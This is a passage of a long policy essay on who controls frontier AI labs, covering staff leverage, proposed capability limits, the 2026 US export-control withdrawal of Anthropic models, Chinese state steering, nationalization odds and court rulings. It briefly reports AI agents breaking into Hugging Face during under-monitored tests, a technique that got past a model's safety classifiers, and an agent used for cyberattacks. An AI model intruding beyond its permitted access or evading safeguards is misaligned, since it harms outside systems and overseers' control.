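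Staff who warn their managers privately may get nowhere. Görgen cites a New York Times report that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, employees had warned that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees had no authority to stop the tests.

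Researchers who leave a lab take their know-how with them. This makes a threat to leave more serious for the lab, but it can weaken the case for leaving over safety, because the researcher may help a less careful rival catch up. Refusing to do a particular piece of work avoids that problem, though the lab can assign the work to someone else unless many colleagues refuse too.

Automation could weaken both threats. If half of a lab's researchers left, Cotra's model implies that research output would fall to about 71 percent of its previous level, the square root of one half. If human judgment were the bottleneck, as in Kwa's argument, output would fall by half. If AI systems could replace every researcher, output would barely fall. So Anthropic's staff would lose their leverage at roughly the threshold the company sets for full replacement. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that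 threshold.

Automation may at first make a small group of researchers more important. Each person who directs many AI agents is responsible for more of the lab's progress, and a lab with fewer employees has fewer people who could replace them. Safety-minded staff therefore probably have more power to insist on conditions now than they will in 2036.

### Attempts by the labs to bind themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier models, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction. Only the labs could act on what the evaluators found. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, admitting the evaluators is the only one of these measures the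 company promised to take alone.

In a joint statement that Clark reproduced, the chief executives of the AI labs Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with signers from Google and OpenAI, said that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down first. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote that democracies can slow down only so far because they need to stay ahead of China, and he considered stronger global agreements unlikely.

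On September 29 about 20 executives and investors, including Amodei, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had lunch at the White House. President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a commitment there that its sponsors called "morally binding." It encourages internal controls during training, a team to prevent intrusions by AI agents, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee.

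Zuckerberg explained that this committee would be each company's own board. An audit is therefore more likely to lead to action at Anthropic and OpenAI, where a trust and a foundation can replace directors, than at Meta and SpaceX, whose chief executives control their boards. No public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

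Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a joint body to set standards, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Unless a law or contract lets it penalize members, they could ignore rulings they disliked or leave.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on capability limits and not cross each one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pre-training. Labs usually report its logarithm, called loss. OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which, with natural logarithms, means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing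 among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 fragments.

Altman and Brockman followed on November 30 by proposing limits that labs would exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. They did not name an outside body to verify compliance or a government to oversee it, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Labs therefore had no way to confirm or enforce a rival's compliance.

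Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that loss makes a poor limit on its own. It doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

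A lab could also adjust its training to make its reported loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training alone would encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a stake in which measure the industry adopts, but the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports his first objection well. A limit on loss may still work better than a limit on training compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

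Each lab measures loss on its own code, so the published figures cannot be compared. An independent evaluator could fix this by testing every lab's models on the same secret text, but the labs would have to give it access to unreleased models. Secrecy protects a lab's lead but also prevents rivals from trusting its promise to slow down. Pachocki acknowledged this conflict when he published OpenAI's figures, saying they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

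### How long a lead could last

Segal thinks the frontier labs are already powerful geopolitical actors and that superintelligence would give them extraordinary abilities. The loop described above could quickly widen the gap between what the labs know and what regulators know. A lab that got a large speed-up its rivals could not reproduce might become the strongest private actor within a year or two.

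Recent history mostly points to short leads. In April 2026 the open-weight developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Anthropic and OpenAI remain close in public comparisons. But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they could miss the beginning of a large lead.

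In 2036 the few leading labs will probably still know more about frontier AI than most governments, but any lab's lead over its closest rival will probably be a matter of months. There is perhaps a one in five chance of a much longer lead, mostly because AI research might be automated. Even then, a rival with more compute could catch up, because if AI systems did nearly all of the research, labor would be plentiful and chips would be the main limit on experiments.

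Full automation would also make know-how easier to take. A researcher's skill is hard to steal, but if a model can do the research, a thief, creditor or government that obtained its weights would have that skill too.

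## National security agencies and control over release

A government can decide who may use a lab's models without having the weights. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for every customer worldwide. The department lifted its controls 18 days later. By then, OpenAI had limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

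### What a state can do to a lab

The table lists a state's main tools from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the state can do with it | Use on frontier labs by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | set terms as a customer, or stop buying | US military and intelligence agencies use frontier models |
| Early access | test a model before the public has it | voluntary tests in the US, expanded by an executive order in June 2026 |
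| Secrecy rules | limit who may know about a project | only for work that labs do for the government |
| Export controls | forbid foreigners' access without a license | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Compulsory production | put government orders ahead of other customers' | the US in 2023, only to demand information |
| Part ownership | vote as a shareholder or hold a special veto | small Chinese state stakes in some AI companies, none in the leading American labs |
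| Nationalization | own the lab and direct its work | none |

Buying gives a state little power over a lab that earns most of its money from businesses, and dependence can run the other way. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic early in 2026 because the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model a few months later to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

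American secrecy rules mostly cover information that the government owns or that companies produce for it, so a lab's own research falls outside them. A lab that takes on classified work needs staff with security clearances, which excludes many of its foreign researchers.

The main American law on compulsory production is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. An official could try to use the same act to demand a lab's compute or services, but nobody has tested how far it reaches.

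### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. A preview version had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected technology companies and operators of critical software through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

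Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and officials help choose those partners.

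The test leaves out other dangers. The ability to help someone design a pathogen, or to greatly speed up AI research, would not by itself make a model covered.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, not until the public does. The order does not limit the time between partner access and public release, and it does not define a trusted partner. If the lab and the officials agreed, a model could stay restricted to trusted partners indefinitely.

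An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, according to press reports cited by Just Security. If Chinese open-weight models are three to six months behind the frontier, as DeepSeek estimated in April, a 90-day delay could use up half to all of an American lab's lead over them. A 30-day delay would use up a sixth to a third, or less if the lab did its own final testing during the same weeks.

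The order also disclaimed any mandatory license for releasing AI models. But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and did so ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers.

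Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a hurried day of talks followed. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

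On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He removed the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed. The department had used a veto over two models to gain some influence over later models, a power no statute gave it.

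### How an export rule reached every user

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over exports. The department usually publishes a rule before imposing new controls, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a license requirement on a company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

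Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident. The letter applied to Anthropic's own researchers through this rule.

The letter went further than earlier controls by treating the use of a model over an API as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model on an American server, the weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to Paris. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought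 the department lacked that power.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it against every foreign person in every country.

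How much an order like this can cover depends on what it controls, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A control on the weights fits the law best, but would affect only foreign staff with access to them. A control on dangerous answers, such as working attack code, might also fit, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. A ban on all foreign use is much harder to justify, because the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

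Americans lost access because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately. A lab could fix this by checking identities in advance. By 2036 most large labs will probably be able to cut off one country's users while serving everyone else. Such orders would then do less harm to American customers, so officials could issue them more easily and foreign governments would have more reason to fear them.

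### Who decided, and on what evidence

Executive Order 14409 had just assigned the NSA to judge models' cyber abilities, but the officials publicly involved in June were the Treasury secretary, who took Amazon's call, and the commerce secretary, who signed the letter. According to the Cairo Review, the NSA and other intelligence agencies probably took part, but labs, cloud companies and officials improvised the decision together, and nobody's authority was clear.

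Amazon has no vote on who runs Anthropic, but its report led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models within about a day. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted this outcome, which cost it sales of those models. Still, a cloud company can see how people use the models it hosts, and it competes with some of the labs that make them. If officials act on its warnings without checking them, they give it more power over the labs it hosts than its contracts do.

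The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

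Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It also wrote that before the launch, the American and British governments and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

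Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that Fable 5 had included in one answer to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work.

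Anthropic had an interest in the result, but anybody with access to those models and Amazon's report could repeat the test. Security experts who asked Commerce to lift the controls also argued that other models had similar abilities, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The government has not published its evidence. Officials may have had classified information or feared that a narrow technique would lead to a broader one, since Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Based on the public record, though, Amazon's finding gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere.

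### From one order to de facto licensing

De facto licensing means developers wait for government approval before releasing a model, even though no law requires it. OpenAI came close to this on June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic order. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the change "bad news." Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wide launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

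The labs then lost some of their freedom to choose early users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites sources who told CNBC that, under a program called Gold Eagle, the government must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House describes participation as voluntary, but the sources disagreed.

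According to Sacks, Anthropic turned down a request in June and received an order soon afterwards. OpenAI accepted a request and waited 12 days before launching widely. Another lab deciding whether to cooperate would compare those two outcomes. Even if the courts found the June order unlawful, the threat of a similar order could still make labs cooperate, because a lab could lose weeks of sales before a ruling.

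The executive order set an August 1 deadline for a voluntary framework to settle how this works. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

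The NSA has a reason to keep its methods for testing models secret, because a published test of cyber abilities could guide attackers. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. If those rules are secret, a lab cannot show that officials treated it worse than a rival.

### Whether the state should have this power

The main argument for letting a government block releases is that a lab may be wrong about its model, and a statute or lawsuit would take too long. In 2025, a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A government also knows things about foreign attackers that a lab does not, and it can weigh harms to people who are not the lab's customers.

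Few critics of the June order reject the power itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and of AI research automation. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that the tests found unacceptably dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that a different administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

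Critics object that this power has no published standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the administration did not seem to know what a lab would have to do to win approval. If so, a lab cannot know which safety improvements would get its model approved. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who has supported earlier attempts at AI oversight similarly called export control the "least answerable instrument" available.

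The charge of favoritism has some support. Officials left GPT-5.5 alone although it could reproduce the behavior in question. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a court fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. But officials also held back GPT-5.6, which is hard to explain if they were only targeting Anthropic. Both companies had shown officials their models before launch, so early cooperation doesn't explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Anthropic's alleged refusal to act on Amazon's report might explain the difference. The record fits a real security worry that officials handled more harshly because they already distrusted Anthropic.

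The risk of abuse exists regardless of what happened in June. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. Just Security adds that secret rules favor the largest labs because, unlike smaller competitors, they have the contacts to become trusted partners.

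Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would review security claims about any frontier model, with emergency powers and protections against capture by industry or politicians. Officials would have options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The agency could still make mistakes, but a lab would know what evidence it had to answer. The secrecy of the current reviews matters as much for safety as their arbitrariness, because outsiders cannot tell whether they catch anything dangerous.

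### How long a withdrawal can last

Withdrawing a model protects people only if attackers can't get the same capabilities elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June order did little for security because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

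*Sovereign by necessity?* describes a later British and American assessment in which the strongest closed models completed the same kind of attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt, on its own simulated network, at about £65. At that price, one success would cost an attacker around £100 on average with the strongest models, and £650 with a model that succeeds one time in ten. The £550 difference would not stop a serious attacker. However, real networks are often better defended, and the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards.

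The same assessment tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July. It also completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, but it did much worse than the best closed models on harder attacks. Given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. Withdrawing one of those closed models would therefore help against such attacks until somebody else offered one as capable.

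Other labs may soon match a withheld model. GPT-5.6 was ready two weeks after the June order, and officials had to ask OpenAI to hold it back as well. They can do this with each American lab, but not with a Chinese lab that publishes its weights. If open-weight models are three to six months behind in general, and somewhat further behind on the hardest cyber tasks, a withdrawal today could protect against the worst attacks for perhaps six months to a year. This is a rough forecast, and the period would be longer if AI research automation gave the leading American labs a much bigger lead.

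A shutdown also does more damage the longer it lasts. Security teams lose the model they use to find flaws, and Glasswing partners had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Foreign customers start looking for suppliers whose models Washington cannot shut off. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

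The June controls ended after Anthropic made concessions, so they do not show how long the government could have kept them in place. It probably could have done so for months if it had been willing to bear these costs. A short withdrawal is most useful for getting a lab to fix a particular problem or giving defenders time to repair their software, and much less useful for keeping a capability from becoming available.

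### How China steers its labs

Chinese developers have needed a form of approval for longer than American ones. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment mostly concerns political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to people in China. They are therefore not mainly a check on dangerous abilities or on publishing weights abroad.

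Beijing also has less formal tools. Officials can launch a cybersecurity review, offer or withhold state contracts and compute, or tell a company what they expect of it. The delayed H200 purchases showed that officials can influence what hardware the labs buy. State investors sometimes take small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops its own AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

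The Cairo Review calls this state steering and argues that it makes seizure unnecessary. State-owned companies build large computing platforms and recruit private firms into national projects, and the government's latest five-year plan adds public purchases of compute, model evaluation and risk management. A lab can remain legally private while the state decides much of what it has the resources to do.

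Beijing has reason to limit how much it steers China's AI labs, because too much steering could weaken the abilities it wants to control. The best labs depend on young researchers and entrepreneurs who could leave or lose interest if officials ran their projects, and a lab that answered mainly to a ministry might fall behind even with plenty of chips.

How closely Chinese labs work with the military is disputed. The Cairo Review reports no evidence of deep involvement, in contrast to Anthropic, whose engineers have worked inside the NSA. But a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

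Beijing could also stop its labs from publishing weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind, for example after someone used such a model to attack Chinese interests. Models already published would keep working but would soon be out of date.

### Whether either state will nationalize its labs by 2036

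Some people in Washington are already discussing public ownership. In June, Trump expressed interest in government stakes in the leading labs, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets the bill as contingency planning rather than a plan to act soon.

It expects Washington to tighten control gradually instead, first with mandatory reporting, then with conditions on releases, and finally with classified projects in which the government gets priority on chips and power. The labs would end up like defense contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state. Government ownership would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck.

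The article lists four developments that could push the US government further: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Some have already partly happened. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the US military relied on Claude during operations in Iran. The government responded with export controls and access agreements, which suggests it would try its weaker tools again before taking over a company.

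Nationalization would also be expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading. Even a 10 percent stake would cost about $150 billion at that price, roughly 17 times the $8.9 billion the government put into Intel. A president could hardly do this without Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority.

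The strongest practical objection to nationalizing an AI lab has been that its researchers would leave. Automating AI research would weaken that objection by making researchers easier to replace. It would also strengthen the motive for nationalization by making the labs look more important to national security.

Mutual suspicion adds to the pressure. Chinese analysts see the Anthropic engineers embedded at the NSA as evidence that American labs are part of a state project, and American analysts often assume the same of Chinese labs. Either government could take over a lab because it believed the other had already done so.

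The chance of Washington nationalizing a leading lab is about 8 percent, assuming a one in three chance by 2036 of a crisis serious enough for it to consider a takeover and a one in four chance that it would then choose ownership over orders and contracts. Both inputs are guesses, and full automation of AI research would raise them. A smaller government stake or a golden share in at least one leading American lab is more likely, perhaps one in three, because it would cost less and has recent precedents.

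A formal Chinese takeover of a leading lab seems about as unlikely as an American one. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might consider it if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if war over Taiwan threatened access to compute. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions, which would give them most of what ownership could.

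## Courts, legislatures and regulators

Officials need legal authority to give an AI lab an order, and a judge can block an order that exceeds that authority. Most of the US government's recent orders to AI companies rely on export and procurement laws that Congress passed before frontier models existed. Until legislatures pass new laws, courts decide what those older laws allow.

### What courts can and cannot do

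A court can block an official's order, award damages, force a company to hand over documents, or stop a corporate reorganization. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, for example, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations.

Courts often act too late to affect the outcome. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024 over its plan to become a more conventional business. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to freeze the plan during the case and offered a trial in spring 2026. OpenAI finished reorganizing in October 2025, before that trial could begin. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, had more effect because OpenAI needed them not to object. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

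Judges also rule only on cases that people bring. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury, so someone who fears a lab's next model could cause a catastrophe usually cannot sue to stop its release. But a lab that loses customers because of a government order can sue at once. Courts therefore protect labs from the government better than they protect the public from labs, though the labs' protection weakens when officials invoke national security.

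### The dispute over Claude's military uses

The clearest test so far is Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department began using Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work, in March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

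Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivering it.

In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

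On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since he would be calling Claude too dangerous to use in one case and too important to give up in the other. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

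The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military and supply most of Anthropic's compute. Hegseth's post put far more at risk than the $200 million agreement, which was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic.

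Anthropic received formal designations under two different laws on March 4. The same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying them, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws involved send challenges to different courts. A company can challenge a designation under section 3252, a 2011 defense procurement law, in a federal trial court. Challenges to designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

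In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that it covers covert acts and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no law authorized the ban on all business with Anthropic.

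She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and the government threatened a designation only after the press covered the dispute. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the increased risk. The government also conceded that its stated concern would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted its terms on February 27.

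The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in detail. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas read this to include a supplier with good motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

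Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The appeals court majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The opinion also raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

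| | Lin's ruling (August 27) | D.C. Circuit majority (September 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | an adversary's | any person's |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | yes | no |
| Why the government acted | mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | unlawful, since the government showed no urgency | harmless, since Anthropic got to respond later |
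| Result | blocks the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors | leaves the designation in place |

The wording of the two laws explains only part of the difference. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which does not depend on either statute. They were judging different acts, though. A refused contract term can explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but it cannot easily explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing for these wider bans than for the department's own purchasing.

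Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it requires deliberate deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Whether "manipulate" requires deception matters beyond the military, because every company that updates its software changes how it works.

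Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that an army cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful missions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to Trump, Thayer also criticized Lin for giving too little weight to uncertainty during operations. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's lawyer had told the D.C. Circuit that the department could deal with that uncertainty by not buying the model. That answer works well for direct purchases but less well for contractors that build Claude into their own products, because the department may not know what it is relying on.

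### What the rulings changed

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

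The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On September 3 the department told an appeals court that Lin's decision did not help Anthropic against the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

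For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot force the rest of the economy to stop doing business with Anthropic. That limit protected Anthropic's access to compute and most of its sales. Before the March order, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect.

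The two courts also differed on how quickly to help Anthropic. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. It took 200 days to reach a decision, and in that time Anthropic announced Mythos and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a court defers to the military, the company bears the losses from the delay.

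Neither court could settle the original dispute. Lin's order did not require the department to use Claude or accept Anthropic's restrictions. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break, so the department had a substitute for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's terms could not cover models supplied by other companies. Its two restrictions would have lasting force only if Congress made them law or the other leading labs insisted on them too.

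### Lawsuits that cost the labs money

Authors won the largest known payment from a frontier lab by suing Anthropic over pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to build a library was not. He then let the case proceed as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim.

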